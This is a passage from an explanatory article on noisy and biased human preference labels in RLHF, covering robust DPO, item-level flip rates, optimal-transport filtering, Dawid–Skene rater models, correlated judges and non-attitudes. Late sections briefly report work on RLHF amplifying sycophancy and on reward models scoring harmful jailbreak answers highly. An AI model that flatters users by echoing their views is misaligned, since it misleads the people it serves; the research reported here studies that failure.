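Chowdhury and colleagues tested the methods by training GPT-2 large to complete film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences, and the researchers flipped 40% of them. After 1,000 training steps, robust DPO scored 0.99 out of 1, the same as ordinary DPO trained on clean labels. With the flipped labels, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. The same correction raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94 when they trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning.

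A second test used Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogue data without artificially flipping any labels. The flip rate was unknown, so the researchers tried four values and kept the best, 10%. With Llama-2-7B as the model and GPT-4 as the judge, robust DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO. This advantage over ordinary DPO was much smaller than with the film reviews, as one would expect if fewer labels were wrong or the errors were not uniform.

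### When the flip rate is high or wrong

The denominator 1 − 2ε shrinks to zero as the flip rate approaches one half. With a flip rate of 45% in the example above, the corrected loss is −4.2 on a correct label and 5.8 on a flipped one. These still average to 0.313, but only a large amount of data will bring the actual average close to that figure. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated that robust DPO needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as much data as ordinary DPO needs with clean labels:

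| Flip rate | Data needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |

When the flip rate ε is exactly one half, the labels are random and no amount of data helps. Above one half, they become informative again, but only to a learner that reverses them. If 80% of recorded labels favour A, everyone might prefer A, with 20% of labels flipped, or everyone might prefer B, with 80% flipped. Chowdhury and colleagues rule out the second reading by assuming that ε is below one half.

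Setting ε too low corrects only part of the error, and setting it too high overcorrects. Suppose the true flip rate is 20% and the true gap between two answers is 1. With plenty of labels for that pair, a learner that makes no correction estimates the gap at 0.57. If it assumes a flip rate of 10%, it estimates 0.72, and if it assumes 30%, it estimates 1.7. If it assumes 40%, there is no finite estimate. The loss keeps falling as the estimated gap grows, so training makes the model more and more confident.

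For a single pair, these mistakes change how strongly the system pursues the preferred answer but not which answer ranks first, because most labels still favor the same one. Assuming a single flip rate can do more harm when the real rate varies between comparisons.

### Flip rates that vary by item

Like β, the flip rate probably depends on how hard the comparison is. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, therefore gave each comparison its own flip rate and trained a small model to predict it. The predictions use the following features:

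- the average length of the two answers and the difference in length;
- how predictable the language model finds the text of each answer, since people tend to struggle with text that is hard to predict;
- the rewards that the language model currently implies for the two answers, and the gap between them.

If p is the probability that the person would truly have made the recorded choice, and ε is the predicted flip rate, the probability of the recorded choice is (1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p), and training maximises this. Christiano and colleagues use the same formula but fix ε at 5% for every comparison. In this method, a comparison with a predicted flip rate of one half has no effect on the language model, and one with a higher rate trains it towards the answer that lost. Training starts with a warm-up period for the flip-rate model, then alternates between the two models.

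Xu and colleagues tested this mainly with artificial flips, which they concentrated in particular kinds of comparison. They set up a random rule based on features like those above and flipped the comparisons to which it gave a flip probability of at least 80%. They then let their own method see only the length features, so that it could not simply copy the rule. The table shows how often a small language model, Pythia-1B, gave the better answer a higher implied reward on unflipped test data from UltraFeedback:

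| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 68% | 59% | 52% |
| Robust DPO | 70% | 62% | 48% |
| Flip rate for each item | 73% | 70% | 71% |

With 40% of labels flipped, robust DPO did slightly worse than guessing. The flips were uneven, so most labels were wrong for some kinds of comparison. A correction that assumes a 40% flip rate everywhere treats the majority label as correct in those groups too, which increases the influence of the wrong labels. On two larger models, robust DPO was about as accurate as ordinary DPO at this flip rate, while the item-level method was 14 to 16 percentage points more accurate than either.

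Accuracy at ranking answers did not always predict the quality of the answers a model wrote. On a second dataset, flipping 10% of labels lowered ordinary DPO's accuracy only from 99% to 94%, but lowered its win rate against the starting model from 87% to 34%. The item-level method kept a win rate of 89%. On UltraFeedback, by contrast, flipping 40% of labels left ordinary DPO hardly better than chance at ranking answers, but lowered its win rate only from 67% to 64%.

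The results without added flips are the best guide to ordinary data. On UltraFeedback, the item-level method was five percentage points more accurate than ordinary DPO, but their win rates differed by less than a point. The large gains all came from adding flips that depend on surface features of the text, as the method assumes. Real annotators' errors may depend on other things, such as how well they know the subject.

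Xu and colleagues prove that the language model learns the right preferences if the flip rates are correct, and that the flip-rate model learns the right rates if the preferences are correct. Neither proof shows that a learner starting with only noisy labels will arrive at both.

### Why noisy labels do not reveal their own error rates

The gap between the two proofs reflects the fact that the learner has to find both the true share of people who prefer A and the flip rate, but the labels on a comparison give only one number, the share of labels that favour A. Suppose that 70% of the labels favour A. If no labels flipped, 70% of people prefer A. If 20% flipped, the figure is 83%, and if 30% flipped, it is 100%. More labels would make the 70% more precise, but they wouldn't show which of these cases is true. Most datasets contain only one label for each comparison, so they don't even give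 a reliable estimate of the share of labels that favour A.

A single flip rate for a whole dataset is easier to find, at least in principle. Suppose A beats B 88% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time. Without lapses, the logistic rule predicts A will beat C 98% of the time. With a 10% lapse rate, it predicts 94%, because lapses limit how often any option can win. A learner could distinguish the two cases using a large dataset with many such chains. This works only if the logistic rule describes the remaining errors correctly and every comparison has the same lapse rate. If each comparison can have its own rate, the learner can explain any departure from 98% by adjusting one of those rates.

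Methods with item-level flip rates therefore need some further assumption or evidence. Xu and colleagues assume that a few features of the text predict the flips. But if annotators often choose the shorter of two long answers, the labels are consistent with both mistakes caused by fatigue and a dislike of long answers.

### Leaving out labels that disagree with their neighbours

Another possible assumption is that similar answers should have similar labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this assumption to decide which labels to ignore. Its method, SelectiveRM, works with ratings of single answers instead of comparisons.

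Optimal transport is a branch of mathematics about turning one distribution into another with the least total effort, like moving heaps of earth into a set of holes. SelectiveRM uses it to match recorded labels to the reward model's predictions. Each match carries a penalty, which is larger when the answers they belong to differ in meaning and when the label and the prediction disagree. Standard optimal transport matches every label, so wrong labels still influence the reward model. SelectiveRM matches only a set share of the labels and leaves out those with the largest penalties.

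Suppose ten answers say nearly the same thing, and nine are labeled "good" and one is labeled "bad". The reward model predicts "good" for all ten. The "bad" label has no close match, because every prediction that agrees with it belongs to a very different answer. If the method has to match only 90% of the labels, it leaves this one out, and the label has no effect on that round of training.

The developer must choose the share to match, and the best choice in the experiments was roughly one minus the share of wrong labels. SelectiveRM therefore still needs an estimate of the overall error rate, though not a rate for each item. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method could fail if wrong labels follow a consistent pattern. SelectiveRM also can't tell a mistake from an unusual but correct judgement, such as one from the only annotator who noticed a factual error.

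For their main results, the researchers artificially flipped labels in three datasets but left the test labels unchanged. SelectiveRM reduced the average squared error of the predictions from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best results from rival methods were close, at 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062. Qwen2.5-7B trained with the resulting reward models scored between 2% and 24% higher on three safety tests than a model trained without any correction.

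Pan and colleagues also estimated how many labels in public datasets are wrong before any are deliberately flipped. They used Cleanlab, which flags labels that look inconsistent with a model's predictions. It flagged 1.4% of labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback (where a language model supplied the labels), 39% in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data and 48% in a dataset of Reddit answers.

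The 39% is hard to reconcile with the robust DPO experiments, where the method worked best on the Anthropic data with an assumed flip rate of 10%. Neither number directly measures error. The flip rate that works best in training may differ from the true one, and Cleanlab can flag a label because the comparison was close or because its model predicts preferences poorly. A figure near 50% may mean only that the labels were almost impossible to predict from the text.

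### A small set of clean labels

A small set of clean labels, which someone has checked carefully enough to treat as correct, supplies the missing information more directly. Suppose that 70% of the ordinary labels on one kind of answer are positive, but 90% of the clean labels are. The clean labels give the true share of positives, so if positive and negative labels are equally likely to flip, the flip rate must be 25%, since 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7.

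In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, apply this idea to individual answers. They note that item-level flip rates are generally impossible to identify from noisy labels alone. Their method also works with ratings of single answers, and gives each answer two flip rates, one for being recorded as bad when it is good and one for being recorded as good when it is bad. The two rates can differ a lot, for instance if annotators are reluctant to give bad marks.

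CleanRM works in two stages. The first uses the current estimates of the flip rates to correct the labels on average. Suppose an answer has a 10% chance of being recorded as "bad" if it is truly good, and a 30% chance of being recorded as "good" if it is truly bad. The method replaces a recorded "good" with 1.17 and a recorded "bad" with −0.5, instead of the usual 1 and 0. These values average to 1 if the answer is truly good and 0 if it is truly bad. The second stage uses optimal transport to compare the corrected labels with the clean ones, matching answers that are similar in meaning, and adjusts the estimated flip rates to make the two sets agree.

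The second stage trains the reward model with a corrected loss. When the two flip rates are equal, this loss has the same formula as in robust DPO, but with a separate ε for each answer.

The first stage doesn't need a clean label for every answer, because it uses information from similar answers. This assumes that similar answers have similar flip rates as well as similar true labels. If the clean set has no answers similar to a given one, the estimated flip rate for that answer is mostly a guess.

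Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the others artificially, with rates that varied by answer. They measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
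| CleanRM with one flip rate for all answers | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Best rival method | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

The method in the second row uses the same corrected loss but a single flip rate, and it loses nearly half of the improvement on HelpSteer and most of it on the other two datasets. This is expected because the flips were designed to vary by answer. On average absolute error, which gives less weight to large mistakes, several other methods did better than CleanRM on each dataset.

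Another variant kept the item-level rates but replaced the corrected loss with one that fits the probability of the noisy label, as Xu and colleagues do. On HelpSteer, R² fell from 0.34 to 0.23. Both losses should lead to the same reward model given the true flip rates and unlimited data, so the difference presumably comes from how they behave with limited data and imperfect estimates of those rates.

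The method did not need many clean labels. On UltraFeedback, the gains levelled off at about 60% of the clean set, or 3% of the training data. Extra clean labels clearly helped when the flip rate was 15% but made almost no difference at 5%. Reinforcement learning with the better reward models also produced safer systems. Qwen3-8B scored 0.79 on the safety test HarmBench, compared with 0.67 without correction and 0.75 with the best rival method.

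In these experiments, the clean labels were the dataset's original labels, before the researchers flipped any. A developer would have to get clean labels from experts or by asking several people the same question, and the estimated flip rates would be relative to those judgements. If the experts favour long answers as much as the annotators do, the two sets of labels will agree and the estimated flip rate will be zero.

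## Disagreement, unreliable raters and answers without a preference

Annotators can disagree because some of them made mistakes, because they want different things, or because some have no preference. Calling a label clean assumes that the comparison has a right answer that a careful expert can find, which may not be true in the last two cases. Suppose ten annotators compare the two answers about the café plan, and six choose the critical one and four the encouraging one. If the four had no preference and clicked at random, then about four of the six votes for the critical answer were probably random too, because random clicks split about evenly. That leaves only about two annotators with a preference.

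A learner should discount careless annotators, represent people with different aims, and ignore answers that don't reflect a preference. It can't distinguish these cases with only one label per comparison. It needs judgements of the same comparison from several people, or repeated judgements from one person.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

The standard method for finding careless raters comes from medicine. Several doctors had taken the same patients' histories, their records disagreed, and nobody knew the true answers. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each doctor's error rate from the pattern of agreement between the doctors.

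The simplest version has three annotators, two possible answers and errors that are independent of each other. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p and q, then

agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

which rearranges to

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p − 1) × (2q − 1)

The agreement rate between two annotators gives one equation with two unknowns, their accuracies. A third annotator adds two equations but only one unknown, so all three accuracies can be worked out. If annotators choose between two options and make errors independently, their agreement rate a satisfies 2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1), where p and q are their accuracies. Suppose each annotator is right more than half the time, and that annotators 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 66%, and 2 and 3 agree 62%. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first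 two and dividing by the third gives (2p − 1)² = 0.64 for annotator 1, so 2p − 1 is 0.8 and annotator 1 is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for annotator 2 and 70% for annotator 3.

The square root could equally be −0.8, which would mean all three are usually wrong. As with flip rates, the learner has to assume that people are right more often than not.

The full Dawid–Skene model gives each rater a separate error rate for each true answer, so it can represent a rater who rarely calls anything harmful. Usually no formula gives these rates directly, so they have to be estimated in repeated steps. The calculation starts from a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, and estimates each rater's error rates as if that guess were right. It then uses those rates to improve the guess and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change, a process Dawid and Skene called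 "slow but sure".

When the raters' accuracies are known and their errors are independent, the best way to combine their votes is to weight each vote by the log odds that the rater is right, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the rater's accuracy. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit this result to Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush.

| Accuracy | Weight of one vote | Number of 60% accurate raters with the same weight |
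|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 2.1 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 5.4 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 11.3 |

One rater who is right 90% of the time therefore outweighs five who are right 60% of the time, but not six. If the accurate rater picks A and the other five pick B, the probability that A is right is only 54%, but a simple majority vote would choose B.

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which two raters choose the first label and one chooses the second. The model gives the first label a probability of only 11%, partly because that label is rare, but the probability would be only 34% even if both labels were equally common. Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to crowdworkers' judgements of what a word means in a sentence, with up to 25 labels per item. They obtained a more reliable dataset than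 trained annotators had produced, at less than half the cost.

Because most preference datasets have only one label per comparison, a developer who wants to use the method has to pay for overlapping labels.

### When raters make the same mistakes

Agreement is evidence of accuracy only if raters err independently. Suppose two raters are each right 70% of the time but always give the same answer, perhaps because both pick whichever answer is longer. A third is right 90% of the time and errs independently. The first two agree with each other 100% of the time, and each agrees with the third 66% of the time. The formula above then estimates an accuracy of 100% for the first two and 66% for the third, who is actually the most accurate. Collecting more labels would make these estimates more precise without correcting them.

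Annotators can make the same errors without sharing a bias. Passonneau and Carpenter recall a project in which annotators marking names in text tended to miss the same hard ones, so their agreement made them seem more accurate than they were.

A method that assumes raters err independently can pick the wrong label even when given each rater's true accuracy. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs such a case with three raters, two of them very similar. For a larger example, suppose ten raters who are each right 60% of the time pick B, and one who is right 90% of the time picks A. If all the errors are independent, B has an 86% chance of being right. If the ten always err together, their votes provide only as much evidence as one vote, and A has an 86% chance of being right.

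Real raters fall somewhere in between, and a common formula gives the number of independent votes that n raters are worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two raters' errors. Recent measurements of it come from panels of language models, which developers often use as judges in place of people. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation averaged 0.39, so the nine models' votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, which would be expected to happen less than once if their errors were independent. *SynthAVE* (2026) found that 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, although the panel still did better than any single judge.

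If raters' errors have correlation ρ, adding raters can't raise the number of effective votes above 1/ρ. People are probably less alike than language models trained on similar text, but annotators who work from the same instructions will share some mistakes. Even a correlation of 0.1 would limit a panel of any size to ten effective votes.

### Raters who want different things

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that every item has one true answer, which may not hold for preferences. Suppose nine annotators like detailed answers, a tenth likes short ones, and all ten vote accordingly. The model will estimate that the tenth is almost always wrong. An accuracy below 50% gives a negative weight, so each of the tenth annotator's votes for a short answer will count as evidence for the detailed one. A standard reward model at least counts that vote in the direction the annotator intended.

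In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study what a standard reward model learns from such a group. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was or how they understood the instructions. In their main example, a chatbot helps school students apply to college, and the company behind it asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families.

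Suppose 80% of users are from richer families and find some information in an answer a small nuisance, worth −1 to them. The other 20% gain 10 from it. Including the information is then worth 1.2 per user on average. But if each user picks the answer they prefer, 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, and the reward model scores the answer without it 1.4 higher.

If the poorer students gained only 3, leaving the information out would be better on average, but everyone would vote as before, so no method could use these votes to distinguish the two situations. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons aren't always enough to determine which answer has the higher average value. The ranking is correct if hidden context adds the same pattern of random variation to every answer, because disagreement then behaves like ordinary noise.

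Errors can help to show how strong people's preferences are, because people who never err reveal only which answer they prefer. If the users follow the logistic rule, the richer ones often choose the grant information by mistake, because they care little either way, while the poorer ones almost never err. Users would then choose to leave it out in only 58% of the comparisons. If the nuisance were worth −0.3 instead of −1, they would choose to include it in most of them.

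With more than two answers, a standard reward model ranks each answer by its average share of votes against the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this is a voting rule called the Borda count. Suppose 51 annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and 49 rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, but A's average share is 51% and B's is 74.5%, so B gets the highest reward. This may be a reasonable compromise, since nearly half the annotators rank A last and none rank B last.

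The Borda count also rewards people for misreporting their preferences. If the 51 annotators who like A best pretend to prefer C to B, then B's share falls to 49%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins. Annotators paid by the hour have little reason to do this, but users who care how a chatbot behaves might.

The hidden context can also be the question that annotators answered. For half of Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, annotators judged which answer was more helpful, and for the other half, which was less harmful. Developers often train reward models on both halves combined. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested such models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each jailbreak, they checked whether the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one.

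| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picks the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52% | 73% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 4% | 50% |
| Trained on both | 25% | 68% |
| Trained on both, with a range of scores for each answer | 32% | 66% |
| The same, judging each answer by the bottom of its range | 13% | 66% |

The last two rows show the proposed remedy. The model estimates how widely an answer's value varies with the hidden context, instead of giving it a single score. An answer that is helpful but dangerous scores high under one question and low under the other, so its range is wide. Estimating the range made the reward model safer only when each answer was then judged by the bottom 1% of its range, which penalises answers that divide opinion.

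The ranges also help to detect hidden context. In a version of the model with an average and a spread for each answer, the text explained 89% of the variation in value for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data, where the model had no information about which question each label answered. Carelessness would also lower this figure, so a low value shows that something is missing but doesn't identify it.

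*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) fits a separate reward model for each person instead of pooling everyone's votes in one. Each model is a mixture of a few shared components, so it needs little data from that person. The models rank the candidate answers, and a voting rule chosen by the developer picks the winner. Freedman mainly used instant-runoff voting, because near-copies of an answer don't affect which answer wins. In a demonstration with simulated annotators, the choice of voting rule could change the result substantially. The method makes the treatment of disagreement visible and open to debate, but the developer has to record who gave each label, and each person's consistent mistakes become part of their reward model.

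### One label or three

Meta tested how much disagreement between annotators matters in practice. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how the company developed the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For this experiment they took pairs of replies from user traffic, and three annotators each chose the more engaging reply in every pair. (Meta also trained models on what users themselves did, but those played no part here.)

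Nie and colleagues trained reward models on three versions of these labels. They tested each model in two ways: on every pair, with one of its three labels picked at random, and on only the pairs where all three annotators agreed. These are the results for the usual kind of reward model, which scores each reply separately:

| Training labels | Accuracy on single labels | Accuracy on unanimous pairs |
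|---|---|---|
| None of them (baseline) | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All three labels, including conflicts | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Training improved accuracy by about 4 points on unanimous pairs but hardly at all on single labels. A developer who had only the single-label test might have decided that the training had failed. A second kind of reward model, which reads both replies together, gained 5 to 6 points on unanimous pairs and about 2 on single labels.

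Some of this follows from arithmetic. When annotators split two to one, a randomly chosen annotator's label matches the majority only two times in three, so a model that always predicted the majority would score 67% on those pairs. Gains on unanimous pairs are also diluted in the overall score. If a third of the pairs were unanimous and a model improved by 4 points on those alone, its score on the full set would rise by only 1.3 points.

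The three sets of training labels worked about equally well. This fits the earlier finding that random errors shrink a majority without reversing it, since a model that learns from many pairs can average out the noise in each. One random label per pair worked about as well as all three, so the two extra labels brought no measurable benefit in training, though they were very useful in testing.

The baseline's higher score on unanimous pairs shows that they are easier. Three annotators may also agree because they share a taste for emojis. Nie and colleagues also warn that engagement is subjective, and that tasks requiring factual precision may need training labels on which annotators agree more.

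### Answers without a preference

Asking more annotators helps little if none of them has a view. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers. He called such answers "non-attitudes". The psychologist Paul Slovic later described "constructed" preferences, which people form while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind.

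Ghafouri and colleagues argue that constructed preferences and non-attitudes are both common in RLHF data. They accept that training on a constructed preference can be reasonable, for example if a person chooses answer A in 75% of contexts, but they argue that a non-attitude contains no preference to learn.

They looked for both in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies out of 100. A program measured the similarity of prompts on a scale up to 1, and they compared the same person's scores whenever it was at least 0.9. In 136 of 683 such pairs, or 20%, the scores differed by 15 points or more. But in only 65 of the 136 were the replies the same, and people may have good reason to score different replies differently. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore limited their closer analysis to the 44 cases in which the prompt, the reply and the chatbot were all identical, and classified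 these by hand:

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | An accurate reply about whether you can bury a geocache, scored 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A suggestion to change the subject from slavery, scored 90 and 59 |
| Misreading or confusion about the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's question, scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a user's political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

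The researchers classified all 18 inconsistencies over greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes, including the greeting that one person scored 10, 50 and 100. This is largely because they counted an inconsistency as a non-attitude when they could think of no plausible reason to prefer one score to another. They acknowledge that a very unstable preference could produce the same scores. They also selected cases where the scores differed, so the 25 out of 44 can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole.

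The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. No annotator rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues lowered the similarity threshold to 0.7, which gave seven pairs of prompts. They judged three of these pairs to be equivalent requests in different words. In those three pairs, 16.7% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and the reworded request 0.

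The averages suggest that the three pairs are not alike. Two questions about how security researchers take software apart had average ratings of 48 and 49, even though 22% of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart. Individual differences in both directions cancelled out, as random errors would. The two reactor prompts averaged 80 and 65, and adding more annotators won't remove that difference. Either the wording misled annotators in a consistent direction, or they saw a real difference in what the prompts asked for. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that others might disagree.

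They report that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. In simulated panels of five, 17 verdicts changed when the panels came from the more consistent half of the annotators, and 11 changed when they came from the less consistent half. Neither count clearly matches the 18.6% figure, and some close verdicts would probably change with any random half of the annotators.

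The measure of inconsistency is also open to question. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a topic, such as privacy, with how much they vary across randomly chosen prompts. Someone who carefully separates innocent privacy questions from dangerous ones may therefore look less consistent than someone who rates them all as harmful. Annotators who counted as more consistent gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness, but filtering by this measure may partly select strict people. A developer who used it to remove noise could also change whose values the system learns.

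Ghafouri and colleagues argue that these inconsistencies are not just inattention, because they persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with content and wording. But someone can pass an attention check and still rush through a greeting. They also argue that non-attitudes, constructed preferences and misreadings need different remedies, such as dropping the answer, improving the question or fixing the instructions, and that the extra parameters in a richer noise model don't show which is needed. They accept that no one yet knows how common the problem is across RLHF data, or whether filtering would produce better reward models.

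One result in PluriHarms is evidence against relying on a single error rate for each rater. Inconsistency varied more between topics than between raters, and traits such as age, education and politics predicted almost none of it. The same person may have firm views about violence and none about financial advice, so a single accuracy figure would be too low for violence and too high for financial advice.

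### Asking the same person again

Repeating exactly the same comparison tests consistency without any argument over whether two wordings are equivalent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. Each comparison showed two answers to a question that the person had once asked ChatGPT. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The logistic rule predicts lower consistency on close calls, but with so few comparisons the difference could be chance.

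Two annotators with identical preferences would agree only 68% of the time if each were as inconsistent as these participants. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time, and Shen and colleagues cite a figure of 76% from an early project on summaries. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but disagreement at these rates needn't mean that people want different things.

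If two answers to the same comparison match 68% of the time, we can't tell from that rate alone whether people are making errors or have no preference. They might have a settled preference in every comparison but report the opposite 20% of the time. Two answers then match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Or they might have a firm preference in 36% of comparisons and choose at random in the other 64%. Answers then match in all of the first group and, by chance, in half of the second, which also gives 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 68%.

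Asking a third time wouldn't show whether people have settled preferences but make errors, or often choose at random, because both explanations predict that all three answers will match 52% of the time. With four answers, the predictions differ. If people are making errors, their answers will split three to one in 44% of comparisons and two to two in 15%. If they often choose at random, the figures are 32% and 24%. Telling the explanations apart would take roughly a hundred comparisons with four answers each, from people who don't remember their earlier answers.

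Letting people say that they have no preference is easier. Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding a "don't know" option to surveys can change the results dramatically. They also recommend repeating at least 5% of items, which they estimate would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling project. Repeated items would catch people who answer at random, but not someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting", because that person's answers would be consistent.

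## Systematic errors that do not average out

If most annotators take "helpful" to mean "comforting", they will agree with each other as well as with themselves, and a reward model will learn their mistake as a preference. Suppose answer A is more useful, but 75% of comparisons favour answer B because it is more soothing. Under the logistic choice rule, the log odds of picking A equal the reward gap times the rationality coefficient, β. The fitted gap is therefore

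reward of A − reward of B = ln(0.25 / 0.75) / β = −1.1 / β

The gap is −2.2 if β is 0.5 and −0.55 if β is 2. Choosing a different positive β for the whole dataset changes the size of the gap but not its sign. A negative β would put A ahead, but it would also reverse every comparison people got right.

More data makes the learner more certain without correcting the error. With β at 1, 100 comparisons give a 95% confidence interval for the gap of −1.55 to −0.65, and 10,000 comparisons narrow it to −1.14 to −1.05. Correcting for random flips makes the estimate worse. A learner that assumes a flip rate of 20% estimates that 92% of people actually prefer B, which widens the estimated gap to −2.4.

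*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that anything that shifts many annotators in the same direction can bias the learned reward, even if their labels are independent. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes annotators who lean towards whatever view the user has expressed. A dataset with equal numbers of prompts from each side of a debate doesn't cancel this lean, because annotators favor the answer that agrees with the user whichever side the user takes.

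### Short-sighted choosers

A systematic error does much less harm if the learner knows about it, and it can even be useful. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied this with simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check a learner's answer against it. A rational planner values each position by its best next move, adding the reward for that move to the discounted value of the position it leads to. Chan and colleagues changed one part of this calculation at a time to create eight kinds of irrational planner, including some that were short-sighted, over-optimistic or convinced that they could control chance events. A learner that knew the kind and degree of irrationality then used each planner's actions to calculate the probability of every possible reward function.

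One test environment was a small frozen lake with holes in the ice and two rewards. The far reward was worth 4, and the near one was worth either 1 or nothing. A rational person detours around a hole to reach the far reward in both cases, so a learner can't infer the near reward's value from their route. Someone who plans only five steps ahead takes the near reward if it is worth 1 and leaves it if it is worth nothing, so a learner that knows about this short-sightedness can tell the two cases apart.

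The result also held in small, randomly generated environments, where seven of the eight kinds of irrationality revealed more about the reward than perfect rationality did, at least at some strength and with enough data. The exception was a planner that weighed losses and gains unequally.

A driving simulation gave a similar result. The learner had to infer which of four reward functions a driver had from the driver's behavior while merging into traffic. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever their reward function, and the learner did no better than guessing, typically giving the true one a probability of 25%. Drivers who planned three steps ahead also merged, except those who cared a lot about speed, who went off the road to overtake. The typical probability of the true reward function rose to 50%.

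These results depend on the learner having the right model. Suppose a learner knows that the far reward is worth 4, and thinks the near one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 4. It sees a short-sighted person take the near reward. With β at 1, and ignoring the effort of the journey, the Boltzmann model gives this choice a probability of 5% if the near reward is worth 1 and 50% if it is worth 4. The learner therefore becomes 91% sure that the near reward is worth 4, and after three such choices it is more than 99.9% sure. If the near reward is worth 1, watching has made the learner's estimate worse. A learner that knew about the short-sightedness would have stayed at 50%, because this person would take the near reward either way.

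Chan and colleagues found the same problem in simulations. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann choice did far more damage than the irrationalities themselves, and could leave the learner worse off than if it had kept its starting probabilities. They set the assumed β at 10. A lower value would have done less harm, but only by making the learner less sure of the wrong answer.

The learner's model doesn't have to be exact. In many cases, assuming the right kind of irrationality at the wrong strength still worked better than assuming Boltzmann choice. So did confusing two forms of short-sightedness, planning only a fixed number of steps ahead and giving steadily less weight to the future. However, Chan and colleagues acknowledge that learning more from an irrational person than from a rational one requires a precise model, and they specified which kind of irrationality their simulated learners should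 expect.

### Which modelling mistakes are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistakes would still matter with unlimited data. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour, usually a series of actions. They asked whether the inferred rewards would identify the best policy, and whether they would rank all policies correctly. For a learner that assumes Boltzmann choice, the answers are:

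| What the learner gets wrong | Finds the best policy | Ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The value of β | Yes | Yes |
| The pattern of errors, though the best action is still the likeliest | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| The pattern of errors, and a worse action is likelier | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| How much the person discounts the future | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
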